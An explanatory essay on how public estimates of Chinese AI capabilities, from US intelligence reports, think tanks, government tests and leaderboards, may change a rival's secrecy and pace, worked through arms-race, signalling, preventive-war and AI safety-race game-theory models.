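# How public estimates of a rival's AI capabilities affect its secrecy and pace

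## What a public estimate is and how it reaches a rival

Governments, research institutes and private firms regularly publish estimates of what a rival country's weapons or technology can do. During the Cold War, most of these estimates were about missiles and bombers. In the 2020s, many are about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly how far Chinese AI systems trail American ones. The publishers usually write for legislators, officials, companies and other readers on their own side, but the rival can read the estimates too. It may respond by working faster, working more slowly or hiding more of its work. The publishers' own government may also act on an estimate, and the rival may then respond to that action.

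A *public estimate* is a claim, published by someone outside a rival's programme, about what the rival can do or will soon be able to do. The *estimator* is the state, body or firm that publishes the claim, together with the side it belongs to. The *target* is the state or firm whose capabilities the claim concerns. *Pace* means how fast a programme gains capability, which outsiders judge by spending, computing power, releases or test results. *Secrecy* means steps that make a programme harder for outsiders to observe or copy. Outsiders can easily confuse a change in secrecy with a change in pace. For example, if a laboratory stops releasing models but trains them as fast as before, an outsider who counts releases will wrongly record a slowdown.

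### Four examples

Every year the US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified summary of foreign threats. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, announced the latest edition on 18 March 2026 in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States. A year earlier, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*, they wrote that China sought to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. Such statements rank a country or describe its ambitions, but they include no measurements.

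Think tanks tend to be more specific. In 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Red Lines*, a report on the security risks of advanced Chinese AI. Its analysts estimated that Chinese capabilities were 3 to 12 months behind American ones. They also wanted the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. These details come from the translation that brought the estimate to Chinese readers, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Its headline describes American hawks as admitting defeat on two fronts, and the translator's introduction warns that the report reflects American reasoning and not objective fact.

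Governments also test foreign models directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about 8 months behind the American frontier, while the developer's own figures implied a gap of about 2 months.

Public leaderboards are the most frequent kind of estimate. The firm Artificial Analysis tests AI models on a range of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and ranks them by a combined score. In late November 2026, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

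An estimator can't always choose to keep quiet. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of ODNI, told the Senate that her briefing on the 2026 assessment was part of the office's statutory responsibility (Gabbard 2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Much of the debate about how publication affects a rival is therefore about how to publish and what to do afterwards, more than whether to publish.

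### What a target can do, and why accuracy matters

A target that reads an estimate of itself can speed up, either because it learns that it is behind or because it expects the estimator to arm against it. It can also slow down, since a firm with a comfortable lead may spend less on extending it, and a firm that looks hopelessly behind may put its money elsewhere. It can conceal its capabilities. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described limits that Beijing was considering in 2026 on exports of AI models, their weights and chip designs. Those limits would have this effect if they reduced the open releases that let outsiders test Chinese systems, though Beijing may well have had other reasons for wanting them. The target can instead disclose more to correct the record. It can also combine these responses, and a target that speeds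 up while concealing is the hardest case for an outside observer. Finally, it can do nothing, which is the default assumption, so any claim that an estimate had an effect needs evidence against it.

Which of these makes sense depends partly on whether the estimate is right. Estimates published close together can differ a lot. On 5 October 2026, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the top Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives the underlying scores from the LiveBench leaderboard as 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. Less than two months later, Artificial Analysis scored the best Chinese model 28% below the best American one. The scales aren't comparable, new models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed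 its method. Still, a reader who saw only the 3% figure would judge the gap very differently from one who saw only the 28% figure.

The target can judge the estimate better than either reader, because it usually knows its own systems and can check the estimate against that private knowledge.

If the estimate is too high, the target may leave the error uncorrected because it likes the prestige or the caution the error induces in others. But the estimator may then arm against a threat that does not exist, as happened in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, and the target may respond by building the capability it was wrongly thought to have. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans believe Chinese AI is more capable than measurements show. Evaluations over the preceding year had consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington kept describing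 China as catching up, often because they mistook a stated Chinese ambition for an achievement. Qian worries that this belief will become a standing argument against slowing American development.

If the estimate is too low, the target learns that its concealment works or that outsiders are measuring the wrong thing. A military programme would probably stay quiet and benefit from the estimator's complacency, while a company that sells its models will want to publish better numbers. If the estimate is accurate, the target learns that somebody has seen through its concealment, and it will want to know how. An accurate report of a fast-growing programme can also frighten the estimator's side as much as an exaggerated one.

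Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguishes misjudgements of an adversary's capabilities from misjudgements of its intentions. Either can lead to war by several routes, including overconfidence, arms races, pre-emptive strikes and a failure to prepare. Asking only whether estimates "cause arms races" mixes several mechanisms that may partly cancel out.

### Four channels

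Through the *visibility* channel, a published estimate prompts someone on the target's side to ask what source could have produced it (a procurement notice, a satellite image, a company register) and to close that source. This can happen even if the target doesn't feel threatened and the figure is wrong, because a wrong figure can still reveal where the estimator was looking. The obvious candidate for an example is Beijing's cut in overseas access to Chinese data in 2023. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, linked that cut to American think-tank reports. This channel should mostly affect secrecy, with little direct effect on pace.

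*The estimator's government.* The estimate first changes policy on the estimator's side, and the target then reacts to that policy. The policy may concern research funding. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expected that year's assessment to put pressure on Washington to review its cuts to research budgets. The policy may also be export controls, legal limits on selling particular goods or technology abroad. In October 2022, the United States imposed controls on the most powerful AI chips and on the equipment for making chips. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that China's AI sector has since organised itself around open models and rapid deployment, partly because the controls limit its access to advanced chips.

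It is hard to predict which way an estimate will push policy. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads after China's advances. Lea took the narrow gap as a reason to doubt that chip restrictions work. People Qian met in Washington wanted stricter restrictions, so that the American lead would be large enough to permit a slowdown, but nobody could tell Qian how large a lead that would require.

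The policy may also be unrelated to any estimate. Late in 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases as a result. But Tom's Hardware traces the tightening to a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and a firm called Megaspeed. A case like this shows that government action can change a target's pace, but it isn't evidence that estimates lead to such action.

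*Politics inside the target.* Officials, generals and heads of laboratories compete for budgets, and a foreign estimate is useful to them because a rival wrote it. They can use it to ask for money to catch up or to protect a lead, depending on where it places the programme. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that one state's military policy can change another's behaviour by shifting the balance of power among its domestic factions, rather than through individual leaders learning something and changing their minds. A target's leader could therefore dismiss an estimate as propaganda and still preside over a larger programme because of it. Glaser's notes include an American example of the underlying tactic, in which advocates of MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each with its own target) exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology to support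 their case.

The same politics can also lead some people in a rival country to welcome a penalty. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how rivals misread each other, observed in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that one side may occasionally regard as a reward what the other thinks of as a punishment. A chip embargo hurts Chinese AI laboratories, but Chinese chipmakers may be glad of it. Outsiders rarely see these domestic arguments, so this channel is probably the hardest of the four to document.

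*Investors and customers.* A good score brings a developer users and perhaps capital, some of which it can spend on computing power. Lea expected the narrower gap to bring Chinese firms a larger share of the market, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations on the strength of superior systems. Four days after his report, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3% figure. But Lea also warned that a high leaderboard rank may be hard to turn into revenue, and thought its price war might keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030. He also pointed to possible American bans on Chinese models, which would make customers' reaction depend on the government's.

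### The security dilemma

Most thinking about how rivals react to each other's strength starts from the *security dilemma*. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Because no authority can enforce promises between states, each fears holding back while the other arms, even if it would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. Jervis thought this fear drove the dilemma more than anything else.

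How strongly a state reacts to news of a rival's progress thus depends on how vulnerable it feels. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the US margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Both camps could have accepted the same estimate of Soviet progress, and they would have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

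Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* sets out two views of how a state should deal with a threatening rival. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises both. In the spiral model, one side punishes the other to improve its behaviour. The other side grows more hostile out of fear or anger, and the first side concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds to it. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* uses "spiral" more broadly, for any conflict that feeds on itself. In the deterrence model, one side mistakenly makes a concession, and the other takes it for weakness, demands more, and later disbelieves threats it should believe.

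The spiral view implies that an alarming public estimate and the measures that follow it will frighten the target into building more, which the estimator will then take as proof that the alarm was justified. Jervis attributed this last step to a failure of empathy. A state that knows its own arms are defensive assumes that its rival knows this too, and so reads any objection as a sign of guilt. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way before the Senate in 1949, when he suggested that only a state with a bad conscience would think the NATO treaty was directed against it. The deterrence view, by contrast, implies that staying silent is dangerous, because a rival that sees no reaction will press on.

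Both models fit a published estimate only loosely, because they are about threats and concessions, and an estimate is neither. They apply to it only through what the estimator's side does, or visibly fails to do, after publishing.

Neither view is right in every case. Jervis thought that France may have been harmed by demanding too much security in the 1920s, and that Britain, which took Hitler for a statesman with limited grievances, helped to destroy Europe by demanding too little. The handout recommends asking whether the other side has aims beyond those it declares, and whether it knows that it does; firmness is safest when both answers are yes. Glaser pointed out that a state can be both greedy and insecure. A warning might both deter and frighten such a state.

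Jervis identified inspection as helpful when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, because it relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers. This is the best argument that a target might respond to an estimate by disclosing more, and it implies that a good estimate could calm both sides. But it only works if the target is less dangerous than the estimator fears.

### A test for cause

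Programmes speed up and become more secret for many reasons, so a change that follows an estimate doesn't show that the estimate mattered. A historical or present-day case needs to meet three conditions before it counts as evidence of an effect:

- The target knew of the estimate.
- The target changed its behaviour afterwards.
- The target would probably not have made that change without the estimate.

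The first condition is now easy to meet. Translations and newspaper reports like those in Huxiu and China Daily show that an estimate is circulating in China, although the few people who run a programme may not have seen it. The second condition requires dates and a measure of pace or secrecy that concealment can't distort.

The third will be hard to establish in most cases. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, asked how each superpower would have reacted had the other behaved differently. He found that conduct alone rarely settles such questions, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. He wanted archival evidence but did not expect even that to give a clear answer. The internal records of AI programmes are mostly closed, so the evidence has to be indirect. For instance, it would be some evidence if a target closed the exact source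 an estimate relied on but left similar sources open.

Something other than public estimates of China's AI capabilities may explain the Chinese turn to open-weight models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks to Chinese developers in the autumn of 2022: the American chip controls in October and the launch of ChatGPT in November. Either could have pushed Chinese laboratories to change course.

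## Arms-race models in which rivals misjudge each other

A formal model can show what effect an estimate would have if two sides reacted to each other in a stated way. This helps in deciding what to look for in the records, but it can't prove that a particular estimate changed a particular programme. In the earliest arms-race models, both sides react mechanically to each other's arms, while in later ones each side also decides what to let the other see.

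### Richardson's equations with a wrong estimate

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, described an arms race between two states with a pair of equations. If x is one state's stock of arms and y is the other's, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two stocks grow. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the cost of existing arms holds each state back. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival. The race settles when both speeds reach zero. If g and h are positive, this happens only when ab is greater than kl, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs the two sides' reactions to each other. Otherwise both stocks keep growing.

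In Richardson's model, each state reacts to its rival's actual arms, but a real government has only an estimate of them. To allow for errors in that estimate, we can multiply y in the first equation by a factor m, which is 1 for a correct estimate and 1.2 for one that is 20% too high. The equation then contains the product mk, so we can't distinguish a state that reacts moderately to an inflated estimate from one that overreacts to a correct estimate by their arms spending alone, because both behave the same way.

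The numbers in the next example are an illustration and describe no real race. Let x be the estimator's arms and y the target's, and suppose that they settle where

x = 0.5y + 1

y = 0.5x + 1

Suppose each side wants one unit of arms whatever happens, plus half a unit for every unit it thinks the other side has. If both estimate correctly, each ends up with 2 units. If the estimator's side overestimates the target's arms by 20%, it sees 2.4 units instead of 2 and raises its own arms to 2.2. The target correctly sees this increase and goes up to 2.1, which the estimator reads as 2.52. The steps get smaller until the estimator's side settles at about 2.29 units and the target at about 2.14. The target ends up with 7% more arms than it would have had without the error, even though its own estimate was right throughout. To the estimator, this real increase will look like confirmation, as in the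 spiral view.

An underestimate works the other way. If the estimator's figure is 20% too low, the two sides settle at 1.75 and about 1.88.

If both sides overestimate each other by a factor of two, the equations become x = y + 1 and y = x + 1. Each side wants one unit more than the other has. They can't both get this, so there is no equilibrium and both keep arming. If only one side overestimates, it must do so by a factor of four to produce the same result.

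### When a stronger rival makes a state arm less

In the models so far, more arms on one side have made the other side want more. Economists call the two sides' efforts *strategic complements* in this case. The efforts are *strategic substitutes* when more effort by one side makes the other want to do less. A state might cut back like this if it decided that it couldn't win the race and that its money would do more good elsewhere.

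A second illustration changes only the estimator's equation, to x = 3 − 0.5y. Both levels again start at 2, but the same 20% overestimate now lowers the estimator's to about 1.85 and the target's to about 1.92. The estimator gives up some of its arms because the target looks stronger, and the target, which still treats arms as complements, then needs fewer. The table adds the cases in which the target's equation also has the reversed sign, y = 3 − 0.5x. In every row, both levels start at 2 and the estimator overestimates by 20%.

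| Estimator treats arms as | Target treats arms as | Estimator's arms | Target's arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | Complements | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Substitutes | Complements | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Complements | Substitutes | 2.15 | 1.92 |
| Substitutes | Substitutes | 1.71 | 2.14 |

When one side overestimates its rival, the rival arms more if both sides respond to a stronger opponent in the same way, and less if they respond in opposite ways. Predicting the effect of an overestimate therefore requires knowing how each side responds.

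The same difference affects secrecy, because a target would usually prefer a less heavily armed rival. If the estimator treats arms as complements, overestimating the target leads it to arm more, so the target would gain by revealing its actual strength. If the estimator treats them as substitutes, the overestimate leads it to arm less, so the target has a reason to leave the error uncorrected.

Both kinds of reaction seem to occur. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) treats complements as a stylised version of the spiral of fear before the First World War, and substitutes as a version of the 1930s, when a lack of deterrence emboldened Hitler. It also cites research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict which found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it. The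 mixed rows of the table may therefore be as realistic as the others.

Richardson's equations have a serious limitation for this subject because they don't account for whether an estimate is published. A secret overestimate would have the same effect as a public one if the estimator's government believed it. In the equations, neither side hides anything or asks why the other is arming. Richardson said that they described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

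### Hidden motives and hidden arms

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, models two states that are each unsure whether the other wants only to be safe or wants to expand. An expansionist state has more to gain from weapons, so a build-up is evidence of expansionist aims and should make a reasonable observer more afraid. Jervis had blamed the spiral partly on a failure of empathy, but in Kydd's model fear grows even when both sides reason without bias.

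A state can also show that it means no harm by building fewer arms than it could. Kydd found that weak states, and states that racing and war would hurt badly, are especially likely to do this. But it only works if the rival can see it. If a state builds a fifth less than it could and the estimator overestimates its arms by a fifth, the rival will see little of that restraint. An accurate public estimate would give states more reason to hold back.

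Kydd's later article, *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), models the hawks' view of arms races and assumes that each side has private knowledge about its own arming. A restrained state therefore can't easily prove that it has no hidden programme. An outside estimate might help it more than its own assurances would, because the estimator has no interest in making it look harmless.

These models assume that one side knows something the other doesn't. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, asked where such uncertainty comes from. In their model, two states start with no private information. Each invests in its military, and then they bargain in a crisis. If the bargaining fails, they fight, and the outcome depends on what each has built.

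Across a large class of models, Meirowitz and Sartori found that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though doing so creates a risk of a war neither wants. If a rival were certain of a state's strength without checking, it would base its offer on that belief, and the state could secretly build less, save the money and still get the same offer. The rival can work this out, so it would not stay certain. The incentive to keep rivals guessing would explain why states spend heavily on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

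Even a correct and friendly estimate harms a target that depends on being unpredictable, because it removes uncertainty that the target created deliberately. Such a target would probably become more secretive whether or not the published figure was flattering. This argument assumes that states choose their arms partly at random, an assumption that Coe (2012) questioned in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*.

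### Ambiguity in place of weapons

Secrecy can also protect a state that has no weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction. The small power can refuse inspections, which leaves the big power unsure whether it is armed. If it is unarmed, this doubt gives it some of the protection that real weapons would. It therefore has less reason to acquire them, so ambiguity reduces proliferation in the model.

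Ambiguity does not always protect the small country. The big power may attack it over weapons that do not exist.

This suggests that a reassuring estimate could speed up a programme. If an outside body correctly reports that the small power has no weapons, the big power no longer needs to fear a mistake, but the small power loses its protection and may decide to build them. Whether it does would depend on how much it fears the big power and whether it could finish before anyone stopped it.

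Two rivals may also react to the same estimate in opposite ways. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, one adversary is inclined to attack if the country is weak, and the other is inclined to attack pre-emptively if it is becoming strong. Any clear statement about the country's capacity would encourage one of them. Whether the country should stay ambiguous depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. A public estimate reaches both adversaries, so correcting it to calm one could encourage the other.

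### A public message from a third party

In the models so far, information passes between the two rivals. But many estimates come from third parties with their own aims, such as think tanks. Baliga and Sjöström's 2012 model is the fullest treatment of a third party speaking publicly to change what two rivals do.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two players who almost certainly prefer a world in which neither acquires new weapons, but each has a small chance of being a type who always arms. Under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain. A player who is nearly indifferent between arming and not arming will arm for fear of meeting the type who always arms. A slightly more peaceful player then arms for fear of meeting that player, and the fear spreads to players who would have been happy with peace. If the chance of meeting the type who always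 arms is small enough, however, the players can make a race very unlikely by talking beforehand.

The 2012 model adds the third party. Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action at the same time. The hawkish action could be building weapons, moving troops or bargaining aggressively. Each leader's payoff is as follows:

| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is hawkish | −c | μ − c |
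| Leader is dovish | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's cost of acting hawkishly, d is the loss from being caught unprepared by a hawkish rival, and μ is the gain from being aggressive towards the rival. If the leader thinks the rival will be hawkish with probability p, then choosing the hawkish action instead of the dovish one brings

μ − c + (d − μ)p

When d is larger than μ, this gain rises with p, so the actions are strategic complements. When d is smaller, the gain falls with p, and they are substitutes.

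Each leader knows its own cost c but not the other's, and the two costs are independent. Baliga and Sjöström assume that some possible leaders are hawkish and others dovish whatever they expect from the rival, and that costs are spread out enough that no narrow range is very likely. Under these assumptions, the game without messages has only one equilibrium, in which each leader is hawkish if its cost is below a certain cutoff.

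Before the leaders choose, an "extremist" in A's country sends a public message. The message is free to send, and the extremist can take no other action. The extremist knows A's cost but not B's, and everyone knows what the extremist wants. An extremist can be hawkish or dovish and wants A to be the same, but both types want B to be dovish.

A has to pay attention to the extremist's message if it might change what B does, even though the extremist's aims are obvious. A learns nothing directly from the message, because A already knows everything the extremist knows.

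*Complements.* A hawkish message works here. The extremist doesn't want to alarm B needlessly, so it speaks only when A would be dovish if left alone but hawkish if it expected aggression from B. When B hears the message, it concludes that A is about to become hawkish and becomes hawkish too, unless B is always dovish. A expects this and becomes hawkish, so both sides are aggressive because they correctly expect aggression from each other.

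The extremist's silence also makes conflict more likely, because B learns from it that A isn't one of the wavering leaders. Those leaders would have chosen peace without the extremist, so B has less reason to expect peace. Both leaders are therefore more hawkish than they would be if the extremist didn't exist, whether or not it speaks. Every possible leader on both sides is worse off, even the most hawkish, because they all prefer a dovish rival.

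For example, suppose that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, μ is 2 and d is 6. Without an extremist, each leader is hawkish one third of the time, and both are dovish about 44% of the time. With a hawkish extremist, provocations occur about 10% of the time. After a provocation, A is always hawkish and B is hawkish 60% of the time. When there is no provocation, B is hawkish about 35% of the time, slightly more than without the extremist. Overall, the extremist reduces the chance that both leaders are dovish from about 44% to about 36%.

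A dovish extremist has no influence when actions are complements. It wants both leaders to be calm, so it would always send whichever message calmed B most, and B would learn nothing from it.

When actions are strategic substitutes, the results are reversed. A hawkish extremist is powerless, but a dovish one can make A back down. Its message, like a peace rally in A's country, leads B to expect that A will give way. B becomes more hawkish, and A becomes dovish for fear of a clash. This leaves A worse off and B better off, but Baliga and Sjöström could not say in general whether it makes peace more likely.

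In one variation of the model, a second hawkish extremist in B's country can make peace more likely, because the extremist's presence reveals something about B and so makes A harder to provoke. In another, a leader who ignores a provocation loses popularity at home for looking weak, which makes it harder for the two leaders to agree to stay calm. In a third, it is uncertain whether B would respond to aggression with aggression (treating actions as complements) or back down (treating them as substitutes). The hawkish message still works if this uncertainty is small, but it fails if B is too likely to back down.

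The extremist's message in the model reveals something about A, the leader on the extremist's own side, but contains no information about B's weapons. So if a Washington think tank publishes an alarming report on Chinese AI, the model can't be used to judge whether the report is accurate. It applies only to what Beijing might learn from the report about the US government, for example that officials are undecided and that somebody thinks they can be swayed.

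Baliga and Sjöström similarly see moderately good news in the attacks on India by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI. The attacks suggested that the ISI did not regard Pakistan's political leaders as firm hawks on Kashmir. A campaign of alarming reports might likewise suggest that the publisher's government hasn't yet made up its mind. But this inference depends on the publisher knowing its government well, which is more plausible for a former official than for a firm that runs a leaderboard. An extremist who doesn't know how A will react gains more from provocation when tensions are already high, and provocation may backfire when they are low.

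### How near a programme is to completion

An estimator may also respond to an estimate by attacking the programme before it succeeds. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a model he developed with Alexandre Debs. If a state's rivals could see its military investments perfectly, an investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly would bring on a preventive war. The state would foresee this and not invest, so perfect information would prevent both the programme and the war. War over such an investment therefore requires some uncertainty about whether the state is making it.

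*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models an estimator with imperfect information about a target's secret nuclear weapons programme over time. The target has to complete two stages to get a weapon. In each round that it invests, it completes the first stage with probability ε or, if the first is already done, the second with probability λ. The estimator sometimes gets a true report of which stage the programme has reached and otherwise hears nothing. In the early version of the model in Coe's dissertation, both sides see these reports, which makes them unusually close to a public estimate.

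If the two sides have no agreement against investing, the target always invests. The estimator won't attack unless the weapon would shift the balance of power by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, and even then the shift may be too small to justify attacking. In cases where it would attack a programme known to be in the second stage, it attacks as soon as it receives a report that the programme has reached that stage. It may also attack after going long enough without a report.

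The silence matters because the estimator knows that the target is always working. Bas and Coe give a formula for how the estimator's suspicion grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the target has a 30% chance per round of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second. After one round without a report, the estimator should think there is a 28% chance that the programme has reached the second stage. This rises to 77% after five silent rounds and 94% after ten. If the chance of completing the second stage is 50% instead, the estimate never rises above 43%, because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have produced a weapon by then, and everyone would know.

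Attacking on suspicion can lead to a "mistaken" war, in which the target's weapons programme turns out to have been stuck in the first stage. The attacker correctly judged that the target wanted the weapon but overestimated how close it was to having one.

The model doesn't include hiding as a choice, so its implications for hiding are inferences. A target in the first stage should want the estimator to find out that its programme is still primitive, because such a report returns suspicion to zero. Coe suggested that this might fit Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programmes were rudimentary. A target in the second stage should want to hide, but hiding only gives it more time. If targets in the first stage could invite inspectors at any time, refusing to invite them would look like evidence of an advanced programme.

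The value of better intelligence depends on how good the intelligence already is. In Coe's simulations, an estimator that was more likely to get a report in each round fought far fewer mistaken wars and was usually more likely to stop the target from getting the weapon. But when an estimator's intelligence was very poor and improved only slightly, it sometimes waited longer for a report, which gave the target more time to finish the weapon. Some of the model's equations have no exact solution, so these results come from a chosen range of values and may not hold outside it.

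In the simulations, a target also had a reason not to look too fast. When the estimator expected the first stage to go quickly, it generally attacked earlier, and the target was less likely ever to get the weapon. Foreign help or greater technical skill could therefore leave the target worse off. But Coe found that some targets might invest as much for a better deal in return for giving up their programme as for the weapon itself. Such a target would want to speed up and want the estimator to know it.

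In Bas and Coe's model, the state estimating its rival's progress can tolerate the programme, make a deal or go to war. Coe notes in the dissertation that the model leaves out milder measures such as containment and limited strikes. These measures are more relevant to AI programmes than war is. An export control does much less harm to the side that imposes it than a war would, so a government would probably impose one on weaker suspicion than it would need to go to war.

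### Estimators who gain from exaggeration

None of these models includes both an estimator that publishes an inflated figure for its own benefit and a target that knows it is doing so. In the Richardson illustrations, the error is a fixed number that nobody notices. Bas and Coe's reports are either true or missing. In Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), an intelligence service can be wrong about whether a rival has a bomb, but it errs with a fixed probability and does not choose its answer. Real estimators sometimes do choose, as in Glaser's example of Americans who exaggerated Soviet progress on multiple warheads to win support for American ones.

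Suppose, in the first Richardson illustration, that an agency knows the target has 2 units of arms but publishes an estimate of 2.4. If its government also knows the true figure, it has no reason to build more. But if the legislature believes the published figure and votes for more arms, the estimator's stock increases. The target then has to respond to the new arms, even though it knows the figure is false. To predict the effect of an exaggeration, the target therefore has to work out who on the other side believes it.

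The target may also care why the figure is wrong. It could forgive an honest mistake and try to correct it. If it thinks the estimator is exaggerating on purpose, it may conclude, in the spirit of Kydd's model, that the other side wants an excuse to arm. The figure would then frighten it more than an honest mistake would, and it would see less point in disclosing its true strength, since the people who inflated the estimate would not want a correction.

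If a body habitually exaggerates a rival's AI capabilities, its warnings should become less informative over time. Like the extremist who would send the same message in every case, a body that raises the alarm whatever it finds tells the rival nothing about what the body knows. A reassuring report from it would reveal much more. But its warnings would also be useless to its own government, even when they were correct, unless officials had some other way to check them.

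The models also assume that the target knows how strong it is. This is reasonable for a state counting its own missiles, but an AI company may learn something about its own systems from a foreign test, especially how they compare with a competitor's. In the models, the only downside of hiding is the reactions it provokes, but a company that stops releasing its systems to avoid outside testing may also lose customers.

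## Models of races to build a new technology

The models in the previous section deal with how many weapons each side has, or how close one side is to its first. A race to build something new differs because being first can be worth far more than being a close second, and because a hurried winner may cause an accident that harms everyone. Most models of such races focus on how much safety the competitors give up to win, and whether they give up more when they know each other's strength.

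In the simplest of these models, each competitor has a fixed capability, so it can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. A drop in safety therefore means that competitors are moving faster.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

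A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − η if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The number η, called *enmity*, is how much a team loses when a rival wins safely in its place. If η is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if η is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. A public estimate that is correct and widely believed would move a race from the second case towards the third.

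Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If the gap in capability is Δ and the leader's safety is s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − η)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as losing is worth at least as much, which is true when s is no higher than Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses

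safety = min(1, Δ/η)

With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, and winning that way would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as losing to the leader. A gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, so the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader takes every precaution.

When each of the two teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η) or 1, whichever is smaller. Weak teams take the most risk here because they expect their rival to be stronger.

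Averaging over all possible pairs of teams gives the overall chance of disaster. When μ is at least 1 + η, it is

public: η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

private: (1 + η)²/(3μ²)

With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2, the risk is about 38% when capabilities are public and 30% when they are private. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

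These averages don't show that public knowledge makes more races perfectly safe but makes the rest considerably more dangerous. With public knowledge, about 30% of races are perfectly safe because the teams turn out to be far apart, but the other 70% have an average risk of 55%. With private knowledge, only about 10% are perfectly safe, but the average risk in the rest is 33%.

Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as more information increasing the danger, but they acknowledge that this doesn't hold everywhere in their model. When enmity is low and skimping on precautions matters more than skill (a small μ), public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. With enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier once μ is above roughly 1.44.

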